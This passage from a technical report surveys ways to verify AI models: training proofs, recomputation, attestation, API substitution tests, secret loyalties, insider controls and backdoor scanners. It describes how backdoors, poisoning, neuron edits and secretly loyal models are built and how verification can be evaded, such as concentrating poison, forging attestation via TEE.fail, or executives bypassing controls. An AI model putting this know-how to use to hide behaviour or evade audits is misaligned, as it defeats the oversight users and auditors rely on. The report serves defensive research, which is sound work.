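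*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes tests that look for traces of the training data in a model's checkpoints. A model tends to be unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this effect fades as training continues. The verifier checks whether each checkpoint shows the effect on the data that the trainer says came just before it. The trainer also commits to a random seed in advance, so it can't try many seeds and keep one that suits it. The tests caught every attack on proof of learning known at the time.

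These checks are much weaker at detecting secretly added data. If a trainer uses all the declared data plus some poisoned documents, the declared data still leaves its usual trace. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method could not reliably detect added data, the case that matters most for poisoning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues tested attacks only one at a time.

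Liu and Sharma's own system records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every update, then repeats a random 1 percent of the updates exactly. If the trainer alters $k$ updates, and the system chooses each update for checking independently, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

The chance of catching at least one altered update is 95 percent if there are 300 of them and 63 percent if there are 100, but only 1 percent if there is just one. In the experiments, which spread the alterations evenly over the run, the system caught nearly all attacks large enough to count as meaningful poisoning. A trainer who put all the poisoned text into a few updates would be more likely to escape detection, though the backdoor might also be weaker. A single update of a large model can process millions of tokens, so it could include all 250 poisoned documents from the experiment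 by Souly and colleagues.

The system also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge its output. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, the system's intended use, but a government or company with a strong motive to cheat might well break the disguise.

### Refereed recomputation

A customer who pays for training can also hire two providers to do the same job and compare the results. If the results differ, a referee has to decide who is right without repeating the whole run. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with very little computing power. Suppose training takes a million steps. Both providers send hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs, which narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps. Two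 more rounds narrow it to 100 steps and then to one. The referee then finds the first operation within that step on which the providers disagree, and repeats only that operation.

The customer gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, or an attacker controls a data center they share, their hashes match and no dispute arises. The method also requires honest providers to get identical results on different hardware, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order in which numbers are added. It made training a one-billion-weight Llama model 67 percent slower on an A100 GPU. With two providers, the total work is about $2 \times 1.67 = 3.3$ times that of an ordinary run. So far the software works only on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers, but developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, mostly with shorter numbers.

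Srivastava and colleagues get matching results in another way. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and logs the cases where another GPU might round differently. An auditor who follows the log gets the same weights. A dishonest trainer could manipulate some of the logged roundings, but the auditor needed at most about 25 of them per step, which is probably too few to plant a chosen backdoor. The trainer must also show the auditor the weights and data.

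### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a trainer show that it ran a particular computation without revealing the weights or the data. The trainer publishes short cryptographic *commitments*, which work much like hashes, to the data, the starting weights and the final weights. It then proves that the declared training steps, run on that data, turn the starting weights into the final ones. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is very slow.

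*VeriLoRA* (2025) proves the training of an adapter, including the calculation of every weight update. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take 69 hours, while the training would take about four minutes.

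These systems also replace the GPU's rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which is much easier to prove things about. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof is then about a different computation from the one the GPU performed. The proof can still be useful, but it doesn't directly cover an ordinary training run.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by leaving training out of the proof. The trainer commits to a finished checkpoint before seeing the test questions, so it can't adapt the model to them. An auditor then chooses the questions, and the trainer proves how well the checkpoint scores. However, the proof doesn't show how the model was made, and a backdoor stays hidden unless the auditor's questions happen to contain the trigger.

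The published measurements come from different tasks and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of the relative costs:

| Method | Measured cost | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and spot checks (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time for the trainer | 2 billion weights |
| Full rerun with a rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | 20–40% more time for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor | 117 million weights |
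| Refereed recomputation (Arun and colleagues) | 67% more time per provider for full training, 126% for an adapter | 1 billion weights; 8 billion for an adapter |
| Proof of adapter training (*VeriLoRA*) | About 1,000 times as long per step | 13 billion weights |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 131 seconds for most of the calculation on a 512-token text | 13 billion weights |

### Repeating a quantization

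Many changes to a model take minutes rather than months, so it is practical for a third party to repeat them. To check a quantized copy, they can run the same conversion on the original model and compare the bytes. Few publishers give enough information to do this. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. The original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148 of them, but none fully recorded how the publisher had built the conversion program.

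They then tried to reproduce a four-bit copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba. The publisher's page listed the llama.cpp version and the name of a standard four-bit format. The publisher also uploaded the full-precision weights and an *importance matrix*, a file of statistics on which weights matter most. The model has 335 *tensors*, or blocks of weights, and the table shows how many came out identical.

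| Information and settings used | On an x86 processor | On an ARM processor |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's page and files | 260 | 140 |
| Plus the exact precision of each tensor | 335 | 193 |
| Plus one changed compiler setting | 335 | 335 |

On the x86 machine, 75 tensors differed at first because the publisher had stored some of them at a different precision from the standard format. The page didn't mention this, but a checker can read each tensor's precision from the quantized file itself. On the ARM machine, the compiler had also combined a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Turning this off made the two machines produce the same result, and in a test on another model it had no measurable effect on quality.

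The agreement also gives some protection against an attack like Thompson's, because the two machines used different compilers. An attacker would have had to compromise both in the same way.

The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated it from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched the publisher's exactly, and using the new version changed 141 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the original matrix and include its hash in the signed record. Liu and Tsai also could not reproduce an older copy of a larger Qwen model with any of the six setups they tried. On the page for the quantized Olmo, jondale gives the llama.cpp version, but that alone may not be enough to repeat the conversion.

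When the bytes don't match, a checker could test whether the differences look like ordinary rounding, but this is risky. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion weights, about two million small random edits could pass as rounding differences. A few carefully chosen edits could have a greater effect. In one test, such edits made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistical checks detected them.

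Merging models and fusing an adapter should be at least as easy to repeat, although Liu and Tsai did not test them. Fusing a rank 16 adapter adds only 16 products to each weight, whereas training runs long chains of calculations over many thousands of steps. The checker needs the hashes of all the input models, the scaling factors, the number format and the exact version of the tool. Some merging methods randomly drop part of each model's changes, so the record must also include the seed.

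Users don't have to repeat these steps themselves. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent rebuilders publish signed results in a transparency log, where anyone could check whether a quantized copy matched. A popular model might need only a few rebuilders.

### What a matching copy leaves open

Retraining a model on a poisoned dataset reproduces the poisoned model. If someone repeated the experiment by Souly and colleagues exactly, with the same 250 poisoned documents, the new model would have the same backdoor and the hashes would match. An exact rebuild of a base model designed to misbehave only after quantization would also have the same flaw and a matching hash. An honest rebuilder who confirmed the match would give users false confidence in the copy.

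A match is still useful because it narrows the search. If the declared inputs and steps produce exactly the published model, nobody secretly altered the weights afterward. Any hidden behavior must come from the starting model, the data, the code or the settings, and investigators can examine each one. If a chief executive ordered staff to add biased examples to the dataset, those examples would have to be in the declared data for the rerun to match. An auditor with access to the data could find them if the bias were visible in the text.

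### Who could repeat an expensive training run

Olmo 3 7B is a promising candidate because Ai2 published its data and code. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so its pre-training would need roughly

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (5.93 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. If a rented GPU performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second and costs \$2 an hour, the bill comes to about \$350,000. A government agency or a large foundation could pay that for an important model. It would get the same bytes only if Ai2's original run was exactly repeatable and the auditor had suitable hardware. Repeating only a later round of fine-tuning would be much cheaper, and Ai2's published checkpoints would allow it.

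Most auditors could not afford to reproduce the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of \$60 million to \$120 million for a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. Most leading developers also keep their data and methods secret, and would be unlikely to share them with a competitor that had enough GPUs to repeat the work. A second team inside the company could repeat sampled parts of the run on separate machines. This would help against an intruder or a single dishonest engineer, but not against an executive with authority over both teams.

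Outside inspectors might be able to check samples of a developer's work without taking its secrets away. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that record the network traffic in a data center. Inspectors would then repeat random samples of the recorded work in a sealed facility with no outside connections, using several kinds of trusted machines in case one was compromised. The developer would have to commit to its records before learning which samples the inspectors would choose.

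Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to use zero-knowledge proofs for the samples instead, so that the secrets never leave the developer. They estimate that recording the necessary evidence would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the largest current models, including DeepSeek's, are mixture-of-experts models.

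## Hosted models and changes made by the provider

Checking a model with hashes, signatures or rebuilds requires its files. A customer who uses a model through a chat window or an *API* (an interface through which programs send requests to the model) never receives those files. The customer sends text to an *endpoint*, the address at which a provider offers a particular model, and gets text back. Even if the provider signs the model's weights, the customer has no copy of them to check against the signature.

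The provider can also replace the weights, lower their precision or rewrite the system prompt without changing the endpoint's name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software libraries, where a company can test a new version before adopting it. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

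### Comparing answers with a reference

If the weights are public, a customer can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the endpoint's. The answers will differ even if the models are identical, because models choose words partly at random, so the comparison has to be statistical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from both models and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Let $k_{RR}$ be the average count for two reference answers, $k_{EE}$ for two endpoint answers, and $k_{RE}$ for one of each. The test computes

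$$D = k_{RR} + k_{EE} - 2k_{RE}$$

Suppose that two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 16. Then $D$ is $20 + 20 - 2 \times 16 = 8$, whereas it would be close to zero if both sources were the same model. To check whether chance could produce a value of 8, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates $D$, repeating this many times.

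In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than \$1 per endpoint. Eleven endpoints gave answers that were detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate used in the team's simulations, chance would account for only one or two. The test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be quantization, fine-tuning or a programming error.

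Honest providers also differ from one another. They choose their own sampling settings and system prompts, and *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a test based on text can accuse an honest provider of swapping the model when only the system prompt is different. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. It scores each answer by how surprising the claimed model finds it:

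$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at the answer's $t$-th token, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprise at that point under the model. A provider's settings shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts the temperature (the amount of randomness it assumes) until the scores center on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, because answers from another model are more likely to score that high.

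Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. It was harder to catch a provider that answers one request in ten with a cheaper model. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the method caught this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. An adapted version of the 2024 test, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, never did in the settings compared. But the new method failed completely in one setting, even with twice as many requests. The substitute there was the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform.

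Showing that a provider serves a model at lower precision is harder than showing that it serves a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could distinguish endpoints that declared different precisions for the same model, with scores from 0.67 to 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing. However, the endpoints in each pair also came from different providers, so the scores may reflect differences other than precision.

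The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 cheaply or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks can support a suspicion that a reseller has substituted another model, but don't prove it.

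Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, but a customer can compare its current outputs with earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied in probability. With the temperature set to zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model stops producing one of the tokens. On small open models, the method detected even a single step of fine-tuning fairly well, scoring 0.87 on the same scale.

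Each day, the team sampled 53 commercial endpoints three times for each of up to five prompts. An unchanged model that chooses between two tokens with equal probability would give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time ($2 \times 0.5^3$), so the team counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight in 23 days. One occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one, according to its public changelog. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, but either new weights or new hardware can trigger an alert.

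All these tests are better at detecting a cheaper substitute model than a backdoor, because the test prompts are unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger. A provider that recognized the tester's account could also send the tester's requests to the right model and other customers' requests to a different one.

### Recomputing the answers

A stricter check repeats the calculation behind a particular answer. Software usually picks a token by adding a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the model's score $\ell_i$ for each possible token, and taking the largest sum:

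$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

If the provider shares the random seed, a checker with the same weights can recalculate the token scores and measure how far each returned token falls below the highest-scoring one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that honest copies agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens, even though rounding differences make exact repetition difficult. The method detected four-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Checking is also more efficient than generating, because the checker can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

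If the provider instead sends short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough to detect the same quantization. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that such fingerprints don't prove the model wrote the text. A provider could produce the text some other way and then run it through the right model to get valid fingerprints.

The checker needs the weights and the complete input, including any system prompt, and customers of closed models have neither. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for these customers. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats and hidden prompts, and later proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation behind an answer match the commitment. The prototype took about seven and a half minutes of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

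The proof's default settings also let a provider skip almost half of the computation in a given category, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times the resources. Song chose the default to catch providers that save money by using a smaller model. Someone who edited a few neurons after publishing the commitment would change so little of the computation that the proof might well still pass.

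### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* is a hardware-signed report of the software, and possibly the model, that a distant machine has loaded. When the server starts, its processor hashes the software entering a protected area and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer's program compares this hash with the expected one before sending any data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs together protect the model, prompts and answers, with a signed report from each chip.

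A hash taken at startup may not cover the model, because the server can load the model later. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server's open-source program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed report. Customers can rely on this hash because they can read the program that calculates it. To rule out the other hidden changes described so far, the report would also need to cover the adapter, configuration, chat template and system prompt, and the server would need to issue a new report whenever any of them changed.

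When a model's weights are secret, a customer can use a matching hash only to confirm that the weights haven't changed. *Attestable Audit* therefore proposes testing the model inside a protected area and signing its scores together with the hash, so that the vendor doesn't have to reveal the weights.

The customer still has to trust several parties. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, lists AMD and whoever physically hosts the machine, who must not attack its hardware. The customer does not have to trust the host's administrators or the software that manages its virtual machines. This suits a small company that runs a model on a large cloud provider's servers. It is much less reassuring if the customer suspects a developer that owns its data centers, because that developer has physical access to the machines.

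SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas by putting a device between a server's processor and its memory and recording the traffic. The attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server. With the keys that sign attestation reports, the researchers could also defeat NVIDIA's protection, so that an AI model could run outside it and still pass the attestation check.

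*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the slowdown from confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 to encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU, and to a delay each time the GPU starts a task. The H100 also leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, which the newer Blackwell generation corrects. Song notes that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a provider that relies on them would have to switch hardware to use it.

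The table compares the three approaches on changes described in earlier sections, assuming that each approach works as designed and that the checker has whatever it needs.

| Change by the provider | Comparing answers | Recomputing answers | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model answers one request in ten | Often caught | Caught if the check includes those answers | Caught if every server must attest |
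| A new line in the system prompt | Probably noticed | Caught if the checker has the old prompt | Caught if the report covers the prompt |
| A backdoor in the chat template | Missed without the trigger | Missed without the trigger | Caught if the report covers the template |
| A few edited neurons | Perhaps noticed | Perhaps noticed | Caught |
| A backdoor that was there from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed |

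### Secret loyalties

The last row of the table includes anything the provider's own leadership wanted in the model, such as a *secret loyalty*, which is a deliberate, undisclosed bias toward one actor's interests. That actor, which researchers call the *principal*, could be a government, a company or a single executive.

Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) describes such loyalties along two axes. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. *Action breadth* is how far the model decides for itself what to do, instead of carrying out something the attacker specified. These examples are invented:

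| | Fixed action | Action chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | After a password, the model inserts a certain security hole | After a password, the model helps the principal however it can |
| **Broad activation** | The model always recommends the principal's products | The model looks for ways to help the principal in every conversation |

The first experiments are near the narrow end. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favor one politician. In about 70 percent of test conversations where a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act. This rate was similar at every size. The model did so at most once in 40 conversations when the user's views were not extreme, and at most once in 100 when a different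 politician would have benefited.

This precision took careful training. A seven-billion-weight model trained without counterexamples also favored other politicians in 19 percent of tests, though automated judging probably inflated that figure. The loyalty also needed far more data than a simple backdoor. After fewer than 900 training examples, the same model praised the politician every time it saw a fixed phrase, while the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000. Even then, the loyalty was less reliable in conversations unlike those in training.

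No public case shows a deliberate loyalty in a deployed model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a leading model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The model was Grok 4, which looked up what Elon Musk had said. xAI described the behavior as unintended. If it was, it was not a secret loyalty, but users could hardly have told whether it was intended.

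Researchers disagree about when the danger becomes serious. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the awareness and independence needed for the broadest loyalties. Banerjee expects catastrophic harm to become possible once AI systems can do AI research on their own, since a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* also raises concerns about present uses. Staff across the US government already use a few commercial models to research and draft memos, so even a slight bias about which option comes first could influence many decisions.

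Banerjee nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than *misalignment*, in which a model acquires harmful goals that nobody intended. One reason is that a loyalty has a principal, and auditors could test for each plausible principal by name. There are perhaps 25 of high priority, and 500 to 2,000 more if every insider counts. But in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, none of the standard techniques exposed the loyalty in more than 17 percent of attempts, even when auditors knew the principal. Auditors would also have to guess what activates the loyalty. With 25 principals, 200 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the search would take 100,000 conversations. A large company could afford that, but the search would still miss a condition that nobody had thought of.

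Another argument is that one attacker is unlikely to control several AI companies, so models from different companies could check each other's work. This seems sound while the companies are close competitors. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one of them will eventually pull far ahead, and its rivals' models might then be too weak to detect anything wrong.

Banerjee also expects attackers to have an AI system do the technical work, so they must at some point tell it what they want, and defenders could concentrate on people's messages to such systems. Defenders could also practice the attack themselves to learn what traces it leaves, though Banerjee calls this only a possibility. Catching an attacker once might be enough, since the company could fire or prosecute that person. These three advantages are weakest against the people Banerjee worries about most, state agents and the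 companies' own leaders. A government can replace an agent who is caught, and senior executives may be able to bypass the monitoring. The comparison with misalignment is plausible, but it doesn't show that the defenses would work against an executive.

### Controls inside the company

Security teams have long had ways to limit what one employee can do. Under *two-person approval*, a change to the training data, weights or system prompt takes effect only after a second person approves it. Software enforcing this rule at xAI would have stopped the employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone. *Separated duties* give different people the power to write a change, approve it, put it into use and manage the records, so an attacker would need several accomplices.

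Banerjee and Aarne also recommend strict access controls, programs to detect insider threats, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. In a *tamper-evident log*, the hash of each entry $e_n$ also covers the hash before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate them all. An *outside witness*, such as an auditor or regulator, guards against this by regularly saving a copy of the latest hash. A rewritten log would no longer match the witness's copy.

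An engineer acting alone would have to get past all of these controls, but a chief executive can choose both approvers, reorganize the teams, or exempt a project from the rules. Two-person approval and separated duties then help only if a subordinate refuses or reports the order, and the executive can have staff rewrite a log that stays inside the company. The outside witness is the only one of the four controls that an executive can't overrule, provided the company can't dismiss or replace the witness at will.

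A witness can't see a training run that the company never logged, but attestation could help. If the server had to report the hash of the weights it is running, and customers refused any model whose hash was missing from the witnessed log, an executive would have to log a secretly trained model to sell it. The log entry would still not show what the model had learned, so the witness would need access to the training data or the model itself.

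Access to the training data could help a lot with detecting poisoning. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 training conversations were. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned set. When about 3 percent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating did. An attacker who knew about the screening could try to disguise the poisoned data, for example by using subliminal learning.

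A government could serve as the witness, but it may have interests of its own. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that every US agency now able to test leading models for secret loyalties belongs to the executive branch, which also buys the models, decides on export licenses for AI chips and enforces antitrust law. The executive branch has good reason to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to its own officials. The foundation therefore proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, possibly within the Government Accountability Office, and reports its results to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

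### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic made a vendor's control over its own model a legal question. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full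 appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument does not depend on Anthropic having made a hidden change. Taken literally, it would apply to almost any company that hosts its own model. A buyer worried about this could ask for a fixed copy on its own servers, record the hash of every file, and require both sides to approve each update. The vendor could then no longer change the model on its own. But the buyer would still depend on the vendor for what the model learned before delivery, including any refusal to help with certain tasks.

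## Searching a model for hidden behavior

Signatures and provenance records can't show how a model behaves. Someone has to examine the model itself to learn that, and what they can find depends largely on the access and information they have.

| What the inspector has | What the inspector can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask questions, try suspected triggers | A backdoor does nothing until a prompt contains its trigger |
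| The weights | Look for odd patterns in the numbers, watch the internal calculations, get the model to repeat training text | There is no normal version to compare with |
| The weights and a trusted earlier version | See exactly what changed | Honest fine-tuning also changes almost everything |
| The training data | Read or search the examples | Attackers can disguise or delete them, and downloaders rarely get them |

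### Microsoft's trigger scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, which Microsoft published in February 2026, describes a scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that backdoored models memorize poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. When the team prompted such a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the phrases that keep coming up.

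It then puts each phrase in front of ordinary questions and watches what happens inside the model. Part of the evidence comes from *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When the phrase is a trigger, its tokens draw mostly on one another, and the tokens of the question largely ignore them. The answer also becomes more predictable, and it differs from the model's usual one. For a candidate phrase $x$, the scanner combines these signals into one score:

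$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta E(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

Here $A$ is the attention from the question to the phrase, $E$ mainly measures how unpredictable the answer is, and $D$ measures how likely the model's usual answer still is. All three should be low for a real trigger. The scanner keeps the ten phrases with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them consistently changes the model's answers.

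Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 87.8 percent. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent.

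The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because incomplete versions often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one of the code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and recommends it as one part of a wider defense. It can't check models available only through an API. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed trigger phrases, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. The scanner also depends on memorization, which may be weak. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found little sign of it in a backdoored model of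 their own. A Lazarus edit to a few neurons would probably leave even less memorized text to find, since the attacker doesn't train the model on poisoned text in the usual way.

### Trying possible triggers

An inspector who knows which behavior to look for could try many possible triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights to test methods like this. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often each produced the bad behavior. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

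A real inspector would have a harder job, because Hughes and colleagues made sure the trigger was on the list. Longer triggers would also take more work to find. Those tokens form $24{,}000^2 = 576$ million ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would require generating about 86 billion answers.

A string that produces the hidden behavior may be an ordinary jailbreak rather than the planted trigger. In one model that was supposed to label harmful requests, 97 percent of the random tokens tested switched the label to "safe", so the real trigger's top ranking was uninformative. Three automatic prompt-search methods produced general jailbreaks and never found a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues could rule out most of these false leads by measuring how each candidate affected the link between the model's weights and its behavior.

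Triggers based on meaning are harder to list. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and tried to work out such triggers from the model's internal calculations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### The Lazarus detector

Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own attack that works without the trigger or a clean copy of the model. A neuron edited to supply one particular token only after a trigger tends to have unusual weights. The detector measures five signs of this in the model's last feed-forward layer, including the size of each neuron's weights and how closely its output points toward a single token. It combines these measurements into a probability that someone has edited the model.

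The team fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on 66 others. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 percent) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 percent). With so few clean checkpoints, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2 to 26 percent. The detection rate may also be lower on other models and edits, because all the edited checkpoints used for fitting and testing were made from the same three base models with the same kind of edit. Zeng and colleagues say that tests on other kinds of edits are still needed.

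They also had two AI models audit the checkpoints directly, with up to two hours for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8 percent of the edited checkpoints. It wrongly flagged only one of the 103 clean checkpoints but reached no decision on the other 102 clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93 percent of the clean checkpoints but also cleared 41 percent of the edited ones.

### Why most flags would be wrong

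Suppose that a hub has one million models and that someone has altered 100 of them. If the Lazarus detector performed as well there as in the test, it would flag about $100 \times 0.914 = 91$ of the altered models. It would also flag $999{,}900 \times 0.097 \approx 96{,}990$ clean ones. The share of flags that are right would be

$$\frac{91.4}{91.4 + 96{,}990} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}060}$$

A flag multiplies the odds of tampering by about nine ($0.914/0.097 \approx 9.4$), but tampering was so rare to begin with that it is still very unlikely. A flag would matter much more for a model already under suspicion. If an investigator thought there was a 10 percent chance that someone had altered the model, a flag would raise that to about 51 percent.

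A second test on the flagged models helps a great deal. In the table, this second test is either Astra's audit, at the rates above, or a comparison with the model's declared base. The comparison is assumed to catch 90 percent of altered models and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of clean ones.

| Tests | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 91 | 96,990 | 1 in 1,060 |
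| Detector, then Astra's audit | 67 | 941 | 1 in 15 |
| Detector, then comparison with the base | 82 | 97 | Almost 1 in 2 |

These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Astra and the detector examine the same weights, so both might well flag a clean model with odd neurons. Astra's false-alarm rate is also based on a single clean model that it wrongly flagged. Adding the audit would let a third of the altered models through, and auditing 97,000 flagged models at two hours each could take 194,000 hours of machine time.

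Some scanners would do worse on a hub. Tanveer tested one on 22 models. It labeled four of the five altered models "backdoored", and labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". The scanner could help an investigator decide where to look, but a hub couldn't use it to approve models.

### Comparing a model with its declared base

If an uploader declares which model they started from, an inspector can often compare the uploaded model with the original instead of using these statistics. Checking hashes or repeating a conversion is enough to verify some copies, but not fine-tuned models.

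Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a model. At each step, the training program calculates how every weight affected the error on a batch of examples, then adjusts nearly all the weights slightly. Over thousands of varied examples, these small changes accumulate in every layer. A Lazarus edit instead rewrites only a few chosen neurons.

An inspector can measure this for each neuron $n$ by dividing the size of the change in its weights by their original size:

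$$r_n = \frac{\lVert w_n' - w_n \rVert}{\lVert w_n \rVert}$$

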